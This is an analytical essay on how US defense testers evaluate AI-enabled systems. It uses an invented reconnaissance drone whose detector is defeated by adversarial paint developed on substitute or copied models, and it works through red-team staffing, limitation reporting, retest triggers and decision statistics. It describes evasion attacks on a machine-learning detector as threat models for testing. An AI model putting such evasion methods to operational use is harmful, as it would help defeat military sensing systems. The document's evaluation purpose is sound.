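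DoD's AI manual requires AI experts on the team that plans a program's tests, and the survivability manual calls for experts in "AI-based threats" in the live fire working group. Both manuals give these experts a role in planning, but neither requires anyone with that expertise to attack the model. DARPA's presentation to SABER bidders listed certification guidelines for AI red teams among the things the department lacked.

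A sensible certification exam could use a detector whose weak point the examiners already know. The candidates would get the model, a defense they hadn't seen and a fixed amount of time. A team that only runs standard attack software would probably fail, and the result would be better evidence of its ability than a list of its members' courses.

The contractor's engineers know the detector best, but limits on contractor staff keep them from playing the enemy in an operational test. They can still help in a cooperative test. The program manager must make sure the necessary red teams are available, so their availability depends partly on the office whose system they attack.

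### The shortage of people and surrogates

*Top DOD weapons testers challenged by next-generation warfare* (Bertuca, January 2025) reported that testers lacked the facilities, tools and expertise to evaluate major weapons against emerging technologies, including AI and cyberattacks. Its source was the operational test office's annual report for fiscal year 2024.

The next year's report repeated much of this. DOT&E's *Test and Evaluation Resources*, a chapter of the report for fiscal year 2025, calls for more trained cyber red teams and full staffing for them. It says the teams also need more expertise in fields including the use of machine learning in cyber attack and defense, and that testers need people who understand software integration and data analysis to measure the performance and risk of AI-enabled systems. The chapter doesn't give the number of vacancies, so outsiders can't tell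 how large the shortage is.

For unmanned systems, the office asks the ranges to invest in surrogates that they maintain and continuously update. It also wants places where several systems can operate together safely, with reserved radio frequencies and instruments to record how the systems affect a mission. To test its shipboard lasers, the Navy will need accredited surrogates for swarms of unmanned aircraft and boats. For autonomous systems, the office wants a credible synthetic range, where real hardware or software runs inside a simulated battlefield.

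The office's request for simulated enemy air defenses is close to what the invented drone test would need. It asks for enough movable shells to represent each type of threat vehicle, with the right reflectivity and coatings. A red team could paint shells like these and park them in front of the drone. But the office wants camouflage and decoys "typical of those employed by threat operators", meaning those that enemy crews already use.

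The chapter has no entry for simulated adversaries that attack the AI inside American systems. Its threat sections cover air, sea, land, space and cyber, and a painted pattern could easily be left out of both the land and cyber sections.

Validation is a bottleneck for ordinary threats too. According to the office, rival powers develop weapons faster than the department develops validated, detailed models of them, and recent electronic warfare programs for ships had only two threat models validated by the intelligence agencies. An office that struggles to get a radar model validated will probably also struggle to get approval for a simulated attack that isn't modeled on a real one.

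### Putting a weak adversary on the record

If the testers can't get AI specialists and the drone faces only nets and decoys, the test may still be worth doing, as long as readers learn what was missing.

The test master plan is the first place to report the limits of a simulated adversary. Under DOT&E's *TEMP Format Part IV*, the plan lists the type, number, availability and required fidelity of every threat representation. Under the guidance on threat representation, it also covers major limitations caused by an inadequate simulated threat and plans to reduce them. Each later test plan must state its limitations and their projected effect on the evaluation.

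An entry saying "threat representation was limited" would satisfy a careless reader. A useful one for the drone might say:

> The opposing force used nets and inflatable decoys. No team attacked the detector with a copy of its weights or with a substitute model. The results do not show how often the drone would find vehicles painted to defeat it. The program will run a four-week bench attack before the next production decision.

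The survivability manual requires testers to record deviations from the approved plan, including changes to the threats and tools. If the plan called for ten painted vehicles and rain washed the paint off six, the testers must report it. The operational test office must agree to changes for programs it oversees, but if its representatives can't be reached in time, the test lead may go ahead and inform them afterward.

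This rule exposes tests that did less than planned, but not plans that required very little. If the approved adversary was weak and the testers simulated it as approved, they have no deviation to report. The limitations section has to disclose that weakness, and the people who write it are often the people who chose the adversary.

### White cards

The survivability manual is stricter about white cards, at least in cyber tests. Testers must report every simulated activity, assumption and white card, along with the results and the effect on the test. The reason is easy to see with a little arithmetic. Leaving aside missions that would have failed anyway:

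chance that paint costs the platoon its mission = chance that the paint hides the vehicle × chance that the mission fails once the vehicle is hidden

Suppose referees use white cards to declare in ten missions that the drone has missed a tank, and the platoon fails in six. This measures only how often the platoon fails once the drone has missed a tank, which is about 60 percent. If separate outdoor trials show that the paint hides a tank on half of the passes, the chance that the paint makes a mission fail is about 30 percent. If nobody has tried the paint, that chance could be anything from 0 to 60 percent, and a report that gives only the six failures could lead readers to overestimate or underestimate the risk.

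How referees play the card also matters. If they tell a platoon "your drone has missed three tanks", they give it information the enemy never would. It would be better to have the software remove its marks from three vehicles without telling the platoon, leaving the vehicles visible in the video, so that the test can show whether a soldier notices. The manual requires reports to record what prompted each response, such as a detection, a white card or a false alarm, so a reader should be able to tell whether the soldiers discovered the attack themselves.

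The white card rule is one of the reporting requirements for cyber tests. A white card for paint would instead fall under the general duty to report limitations, which leaves more to the testers' judgment.

### The test office's judgment, and the 2025 cuts

The operational test office judges a test before and after it runs. No operational or live fire test of a program under its oversight may start until the office has approved the test plan and resources as adequate. Afterward, its staff analyze the data separately from the service's test agency, and the office reports to the Secretary, Congress and others. It must report whether the testing was adequate, separately from how well the weapon did. A drone could find every vehicle on the range, and the office could still find the test inadequate because the adversary was too weak.

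This check applies only to programs on the oversight list. A program can be listed for its cost, for the level of interest from Congress or the department, or for providing a critical combat capability. A cheap reconnaissance drone might meet none of these criteria, in which case only its own service would judge the simulated adversary.

The office now has fewer people for this work. In May 2025, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered it cut to 30 civilians, 15 military personnel and one senior executive, about half its previous size. In his memorandum, he cited an internal review that had found redundant and nonessential functions beyond those required by law, and he argued that they slowed the fielding of weapons. Senator Jack Reed, the leading Democrat on the Senate Armed Services Committee, called the decision reckless and warned that the office might be unable to oversee critical programs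 properly.

The argument about speed has some merit. A review that takes months can delay a drone that troops need now, while the enemy's tactics change. The services' own test agencies also still don't answer to program offices. But a weak adversary is easy to miss in a long test plan. The reviewer has to notice that a plan lists "evasion" without saying how long testers will attempt it, and has to know enough about machine learning to see why that matters. A smaller staff will presumably have less time for this and may have fewer people able to do it.

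In the resources chapter, the office says it plans to study the department's whole test workforce to understand the impact of "recent T&E workforce reductions" and find gaps in expertise. It would have been better to do the study before the cuts. DOT&E (2026) announced that the full report went to Congress on March 13, 2026. The previous year's report was out by the end of January, though the office doesn't link the later date to the cuts.

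Carroll Quade, who was performing the director's duties, signed the report. In its introduction, DOT&E promises to reexamine and overhaul test policy, guidance and manuals, so the rules of December 2024 may soon change. The office also wants to greatly reduce, or even eliminate, the separation between contractor, developmental and operational testing.

Closer integration of contractor and government testing could help or hurt when the tests involve attacks on AI. Government testers who join the contractor's early tests could attack the detector while retraining it is still cheap. But a program could count the contractor's own attacks toward the operational result, and people who invent defenses have a poor record of breaking them. The 2024 instruction requires a formal process for deciding which earlier data qualify. Those running it would have to consider who carried out each attack and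 how long they tried.

### What should trigger a new test

This approval applies to one version of the drone and one description of the enemy. The 2024 instruction's reasons for follow-on testing after a system is in service include changes to the system, falling performance, a new environment or mission, and new threats. The instruction calls for "more dynamic" testing of AI-enabled systems and of systems whose adversaries change quickly. Program managers must agree with the testers on triggers, which should be clear and quantifiable, such as the passage of time. The AI manual also requires criteria for retesting a model after fielding and a plan for monitoring it.

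Neither document supplies the criteria. For the drone, they might look like this:

| Event | What may have changed | Useful first response |
|---|---|---|
| Engineers retrain the detector or compress it for a new computer | Old patterns may stop working and new ones may start | Search for new patterns against the new version |
| A drone disappears with its computer intact, or hackers enter the developer's servers | The enemy may have the weights | Use the existing results for the captured-model adversary, or run that test if nobody has |
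| A new VOLT report credits the enemy with greater abilities | The approved adversary is out of date | Compare the report with each entry on the adversary form |
| Troops photograph unfamiliar paint | The enemy may have a working pattern | Run the photographs through the fielded version |
| Platoons start to fly higher, or the drone gets a new camera | The detector sees vehicles differently | Repeat the outdoor flights |

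If the testers have already tried both a substitute-model and a captured-model adversary, a suspected leak may require no new tests. Losing a drone doesn't change either score, only which one a commander should rely on. An army that skipped the captured-model test will have to arrange it in a hurry, when the enemy may already be studying the model.

Retraining is harder to deal with because the team has to repeat the search on the new weights. The survivability manual has testers reuse the previously approved plan for regression testing, which checks that an update hasn't broken anything or brought back an old fault. This works well for ordinary software, but for the drone, replaying last year's patterns would show only that the new detector handles those patterns, which may well have been in its training data.

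A numerical trigger also needs enough data behind it. Suppose optimized paint hid the vehicle on 72 of 100 simulated passes with the old model and on 60 of 100 with the new one. The standard error of the difference, a measure of how much it would vary by chance, is:

√(0.72 × 0.28 / 100 + 0.60 × 0.40 / 100) ≈ 0.066

The 12-point improvement is only 1.8 times its standard error, so it could easily be luck. With 1,000 passes for each model, the standard error falls to about 2.1 points, and the same improvement would be convincing. Simulated passes need few resources, and under the AI manual, testers should automate regression and security testing as far as possible. A program could rerun the search overnight after each update, and testers could return to the range only when the result changes by more than an agreed amount.

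Monitoring in the field may miss the most important event, which is paint successfully hiding tanks from the drone's detector. The AI manual calls for timely detection of data drift, meaning that the pictures the drone now sees differ from those it was trained on. But paint that works can change a familiar scene only slightly, and the detector's lower count looks exactly like a day with fewer tanks. People would have to check a sample of the drone's footage by eye, including footage in which the software found nothing.

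The manual also provides for returning a troubled system to an earlier version. That might defeat a pattern tuned to the newest weights, but patterns often transfer between similar models. The testers should therefore try the pattern on the earlier version before anyone relies on switching back.

### How often the documents change

Threat documents change slowly by comparison, and the 2021 guidebook sets no renewal interval for VOLT reports. DoD's master plan manual has programs update the plan at acquisition decisions, which can be years apart, or after major program changes. Its examples of major changes are those in funding, acquisition and capability, and don't include a new enemy tactic. The survivability manual partly makes up for this by requiring the risk assessment behind the plan to keep up with the threat throughout the system's life.

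In the war in Ukraine, drone makers and jamming crews have had to adapt to each other within months, and sometimes within weeks. When jammers cut the radio links, both sides began flying drones on long fiber-optic cables, which radio jamming doesn't affect. A test against the previous year's jammers would have taught testers little about such a drone, and a threat report that waited for the next acquisition decision could have missed both the jamming and the switch to cables.

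Approval can't easily keep up with that pace. The operational test office normally wants a final test plan at least 30 days before a test starts, although the parties can agree on a different schedule. If the drone's developers release a new detector every month, or 120 over ten years of service, the plan for testing one version would still be waiting for approval when the next came out.

The office could instead approve the attack procedure once. The plan would name the team and specify the adversary's knowledge, paint, computing power and time. The team would then compute new patterns for each version without seeking approval again. The office would review the procedure when the adversary's assumed resources changed, perhaps once a year or after the loss of a drone. This fits the idea of validating the enemy's means, because those change much more slowly than the patterns.

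Fresh patterns would also keep the test useful after its results are published. Once a report describes a pattern that defeated the drone, the developer will reasonably train the next detector to recognize it. After that, the pattern only tests whether the repair worked, and someone has to produce a new one to test how the drone handles patterns it wasn't trained on.

The fastest purchases are the least likely to go through these checks. According to the 2024 instruction, follow-on operational testing generally doesn't apply to programs on the urgent acquisition pathway or the middle tier, a quicker route for prototypes and rapid fielding. An army that needs drones quickly would naturally use one of these routes. Under DAU's guide for major programs, test agencies check any later change that materially affects performance, but that guide covers the slower route.

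Outdoor tests might at least become cheaper to repeat. The Center for a New American Security (CNAS, 2025), a Washington research organization, recommends that the department broaden its test safety policies to suit AI-enabled and autonomous systems, because a failure doesn't endanger people in the same way when nobody is aboard. If a small drone crashes into an empty field while searching for painted tanks, the testers lose some equipment. Safety rules written for piloted aircraft could make the same flight too slow and expensive to repeat after every few updates.

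## A worked example: testing a target-recognition system

Suppose an army has to decide whether to buy the reconnaissance drone. The numbers in this example are invented and unrelated to those in earlier examples. The army requires the drone's detector to recognize at least 70 percent of enemy vehicles. A trial is one pass over one vehicle, and it succeeds if the software marks the vehicle. The army also limits false alarms, because a detector could find every vehicle by marking everything it sees. The drone stays within that limit in every test.

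According to the threat report, enemy crews use nets and inflatable decoys. The report also forecasts that the enemy will collect fallen drones and that its engineers could attack a detector if they had one. The analysts estimate a 70 percent chance that the enemy will know nothing useful about the model, a 25 percent chance that it will have partial knowledge, and a 5 percent chance that it will have an exact copy. The planner fills in the specification form for an adversary at each of these three levels of knowledge, and the testers fly 30 trials against each.

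| Adversary | Vehicles recognized | 95 percent interval | Lower limit at 80 percent confidence |
|---|---|---|---|
| No knowledge: nets and decoys | 24 of 30 (80 percent) | 63 to 90 percent | 73 percent |
| Partial knowledge: paint developed on a substitute model | 15 of 30 (50 percent) | 33 to 67 percent | 42 percent |
| Full knowledge: paint developed on a copy of the model | 6 of 30 (20 percent) | 10 to 37 percent | 15 percent |

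The last result is harsher than the RAND field test would suggest, but it is useful for showing how a decision can go wrong.

### What thirty trials can show

The drone found 80 percent of the vehicles under nets, which looks like a comfortable pass. But 30 trials are a small sample, and a slightly lucky week could produce the same score from a drone that finds only 65 percent in the long run. The intervals in the table come from the Wilson method, a standard one that NIST includes in its statistics handbook. For an observed success rate p in n trials, the ends of the interval are:

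(p + z²/2n ± z × √(p(1 − p)/n + z²/4n²)) / (1 + z²/n)

For a 95 percent interval, z is 1.96. With p = 0.8 and n = 30, this gives (0.864 ± 0.157) / 1.128, or about 63 to 90 percent. If the testers repeated the exercise many times, about 95 in 100 such intervals would contain the drone's true rate. The interval extends below 70 percent, so at this level of confidence the test can't show that the drone meets the requirement.

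The testers can work out how many trials they would need if the drone kept scoring 80 percent. The lower end of the interval reaches 70 percent when the gap between the two rates equals 1.96 standard errors:

0.80 − 0.70 = 1.96 × √(0.70 × 0.30 / n), so n ≈ 81

Even 81 trials are a bare minimum. The drone would need 65 successes to pass, and a drone with a true success rate of exactly 80 percent would get that many only slightly more than half the time. The testers would need about 150 trials to give that drone a four-in-five chance of passing.

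A less strict standard would change the verdict. The US Navy's operational testers typically design for 80 percent confidence, according to the Operational Test and Evaluation Force's *OT Statistical Test Design and Analysis Handbook* (2020). They count a threshold as met if it is below the lower limit of a one-sided interval, which allows for error in only one direction. By that standard, 24 successes in 30 trials are just enough, because the lower limit is 73 percent. However, a drone that truly finds only 70 percent of targets would score 24 or more about 16 percent of the time. The handbook advises analysts to demand more confidence when a wrong conclusion would have serious consequences. Eighty percent seems defensible for a cheap drone whose operator watches the video, but not for a version that sends targets straight to the artillery.

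Thirty trials are enough to show that the drone does not meet the requirement against paint, because even the upper ends of those two intervals, 67 and 37 percent, are below it.

All of this assumes that the trials are independent. If the testers flew five passes over each of six vehicles, a well-hidden vehicle would probably escape detection several times in a row. Suppose the correlation between passes over the same vehicle is 0.5. The 30 passes then contain about as much information as 30 / (1 + 4 × 0.5) = 10 independent ones, and the interval for nets and decoys widens to between 49 and 94 percent. Adding vehicles would narrow it more than adding passes over the same six.

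The testers could also learn more from the same flights by recording the distance at which the detector first marks each vehicle, not just whether it detects the vehicle. The Navy handbook says that success-or-failure measures can need five to ten times as many resources as continuous ones. The testers would still have to connect the distance to the 70 percent requirement.

### Weighing what the enemy knows

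The simplest way to combine the three results is to weight each score by the chance of meeting that adversary:

0.70 × 80 + 0.25 × 50 + 0.05 × 20 = 69.5 percent

The drone just misses the requirement. But if the analysts had put the chance of full knowledge at 4 percent and the chance of no knowledge at 71 percent, the average would be 70.1 percent and the drone would pass. No analyst can tell a 4 percent chance from a 5 percent chance of something that has never happened. The trials add more uncertainty, since running 30 against each adversary gives the average a standard error of about 5.6 points.

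It is more useful to ask how likely full knowledge would have to be to change the decision. If the enemy could have only no knowledge or full knowledge, the drone would drop from 80 toward 20 percent as full knowledge became more likely, and the break-even chance would be:

(80 − 70) / (80 − 20) ≈ 17 percent

The 25 percent chance of partial knowledge alone lowers the drone's average by 7.5 of the 10 points by which it beats the requirement. The break-even chance of full knowledge therefore falls from 17 percent to about 4 percent. This makes the question much harder, because an analyst may be able to say whether the chance is above or below 17 percent without being able to choose between 4 and 5 percent.

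These chances also grow over time. Suppose the enemy has a 1 percent chance each month of recovering a drone with a readable computer. The chance that it has done so at least once is about 5 percent after five months, passes 17 percent in the nineteenth month, and reaches 70 percent after ten years. A threat report that gives 5 percent without a date could support buying the drone for one short campaign, but would be little help in deciding whether to keep it in service for a decade.

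### Why the average misleads

The average of 69.5 percent doesn't describe any situation a platoon will meet, because every drone carries the same model. If the enemy has a copy, every drone becomes vulnerable to the same paint at once.

The drones face a single enemy, and what it knows applies to every pass. In 100 passes over enemy vehicles, the chance of finding fewer than 40 is about 5 percent, almost all of it from the case in which the enemy has the model and the drones find about 20. If each pass instead met a different enemy, chosen at random with the analysts' probabilities, the drones would find about 70 vehicles, and the chance of finding fewer than 40 would be less than one in a billion.

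Armies often make up for unreliable equipment by using more of it, but that works poorly against paint developed on the copied model. If three drones search the same area and their misses are independent, they will find 99 percent of vehicles under nets but only 49 percent of painted vehicles. Misses on the painted vehicles probably won't be independent, because all three drones run the same software and look at the same paint, so the true figure could be much closer to 20 percent.

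The enemy also chooses when to use what it knows. Its commanders might save the paint for a large attack, because using it earlier could reveal it. The drones would then perform well for months and fail in the most important battle.

The average would still correctly measure expected harm if each missed vehicle did the same harm, whether the misses came together or separately. It is also a reasonable way to compare many small purchases. But it is a poor measure when missing most of the vehicles in one battle is much worse than missing a few in each of many battles, which is usually true for a platoon that plans its movements around the drone's reports.

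### Three decision rules

The 70 percent requirement doesn't specify an adversary. The company could say that it built the drone to find vehicles under nets, and the testers could reply that it should find enemy vehicles however they are painted. DoD's (2024) manual on test master plans requires programs to describe and justify the threats used to evaluate a system, which should reveal this disagreement before the test. But the manual doesn't set a rule for combining scores against different adversaries.

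The army could use the average, require 70 percent against the worst adversary, or set a separate minimum for each adversary. Suppose the platoon's commander can still complete the mission if the drone finds 40 percent of vehicles, and the platoon finds 10 percent with binoculars alone. The minimums are then 70 percent against nets and decoys, 40 percent against an enemy with partial knowledge, and 10 percent against an enemy with the model.

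| Rule | Comparison | Decision | What would reverse it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average of at least 70 percent | 69.5 against 70 | Reject | Lowering the chance of full knowledge from 5 to 4 percent |
| At least 70 percent against the worst adversary | 20 against 70 | Reject | A far more robust detector, or leaving out the tests with paint |
| A floor for each adversary, at 80 percent confidence | 73 against 70, 42 against 40, and 15 against 10 | Accept | Raising any floor by a few points, or asking for 95 percent confidence |

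The worst-case rule makes sense when a single failure would be intolerable, as with a weapon that fires without anyone checking its target. This drone fails that rule, although it would help the platoon in most circumstances. Every competing drone would probably fail it too.

The worst-score rule also lets a program improve its result by testing less. If the drone's program office skips the attack on the copied model, the worst score becomes 50 percent. If it skips both tests with paint, the worst score is 80 percent and the drone passes. The average rule has the same problem if officials give an untested adversary no weight. With separate floors, a skipped test shows up as a missing result next to a minimum score that was already agreed.

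Separate floors seem the best of the three options for this purchase. The army doesn't have to agree on how likely an enemy is to capture the model before deciding whether the drone passed, and each failure points to something the developers or the platoon could change. But the floors are judgments, and officials who have already seen the scores could set the floors to fit them. The master plan is the natural place to set them in advance, since DoD already requires it to align measures and evaluation criteria with each purchasing decision.

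The 10 percent floor also needs care, because it is the share the platoon finds with binoculars when its soldiers are searching hard. If they come to trust the drone and stop looking, a drone that finds 20 percent could leave them little better off, or even worse off if they cross open ground because the screen is empty. The army should therefore compare platoons with and without the drone while the painted vehicles are on the range. Under the floor rule, a sensible decision would be to buy the drone for units that keep someone watching the video, and not to connect it to the artillery.

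### The limits statement for each test

DoD's instruction on operational and live fire testing (2024) requires test reports to record test conditions and limitations along with the data. Under the master plan manual, programs should also quantify limitations where possible. For the three tests in the example, honest statements of the conditions and limitations could be quite short.

For the test with nets and decoys:

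> Version 4 of the detector recognized 24 of 30 vehicles (95 percent confidence interval, 63 to 90 percent), so the test does not establish at that confidence level that the detector meets the 70 percent requirement. The opposing force knew nothing about the model, so the result does not apply to vehicles painted to defeat it.

For the test with the substitute model:

Version 4 recognized 15 of 30 vehicles (95 percent interval, 33 to 67 percent). Two engineers spent four weeks developing one pattern on a detector they had trained themselves. An enemy with more time, or with a detector more like Version 4, could hide more vehicles.

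For the test with the copied model:

The same engineers, with the same paint and time, developed one pattern on an exact copy of Version 4. Version 4 recognized 6 of 30 vehicles painted with that pattern (95 percent interval, 10 to 37 percent). The test does not measure how likely the enemy is to obtain a copy. A stronger team could lower the score further.

The intervals apply to one pattern because they account only for chance variation between trials. Thirty passes over vehicles with the same pattern show how well that pattern works, but another team's pattern might do much better or worse. To measure the differences between patterns, a program would have to pay for several and could fly fewer passes over each.

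The 69.5 percent average is not in any of the statements because it depends on the intelligence estimate as well as the tests. It belongs in the decision paper beside the analysts' probabilities, where a commander can replace those probabilities when the enemy captures a drone.

### What retraining does to the results

Suppose the company adds pictures of the painted vehicles to its training data and delivers Version 5. The testers repeat the trials, with enough passes to trust the figures:

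| Test | Version 4 | Version 5 |
|---|---|---|
| Nets and decoys | 80 percent | 76 percent |
| Paint developed on a substitute model | 50 percent | 55 percent |
| The old paint, developed on a copy of Version 4 | 20 percent | 65 percent |
| New paint, developed on a copy of Version 5 | Not applicable | 30 percent |

The company could truthfully advertise an improvement from 20 to 65 percent. Against new paint, though, the improvement is only from 20 to 30 percent. The difference is enough to reverse the decision under the average rule. With the analysts' original probabilities, using the score against the old paint gives:

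0.70 × 76 + 0.25 × 55 + 0.05 × 65 = 70.2 percent

Using the score against the new paint gives Version 5 an average of 68.5 percent, lower than Version 4's. Version 5 is better against both adversaries with paint, but nets have most of the weight in the average, and Version 5 is slightly worse against them. If the chance of partial knowledge stays at 25 percent, Version 5 has the better average only when the chance of full knowledge is above 12.5 percent. Version 5 still meets all three floors on these figures.

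The 65 percent figure is still useful because it applies to an enemy who has copied Version 4 but hasn't yet recovered a drone with Version 5. Frequent retraining could therefore provide some protection. If the enemy has a 1 percent chance of capturing a drone each month, replacing the model every six months would keep the chance that the enemy holds the current version below 6 percent. How much that helps depends on how well paint patterns developed against old versions work against new ones, which the army can measure by keeping its old patterns and flying new versions against them.

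After retraining, the new trials test a different model from the earlier ones, but the testers may be tempted to combine the results because they need about 81 trials against nets and decoys and already have 30. If Version 5 succeeds in 41 of 51 new trials, the combined total is 65 of 81, just enough to pass at the 95 percent level. DoD warns in its AI manual that different training runs can produce different models even from the same training data, and here the data changed too. DoD's instruction requires a review of earlier test data that later software changes may have affected.

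The testers could try to prove that the two versions are equivalent against nets. The Operational Test and Evaluation Force cautions that failing to find a difference between two systems doesn't show that they perform alike, and it describes a separate method for showing that they do. The testers would need about 145 trials with each version to show, at the Navy's usual 80 percent levels, that the versions differ by less than 10 points. Flying 81 new trials with Version 5 would be cheaper.

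The army should keep Version 4 and its limits statements together, in case it has to go back to that version. If it does so after the enemy has copied Version 4, the analysts' original probabilities no longer apply, and commanders should expect the drones to find about 20 percent of the vehicles that carry the paint.
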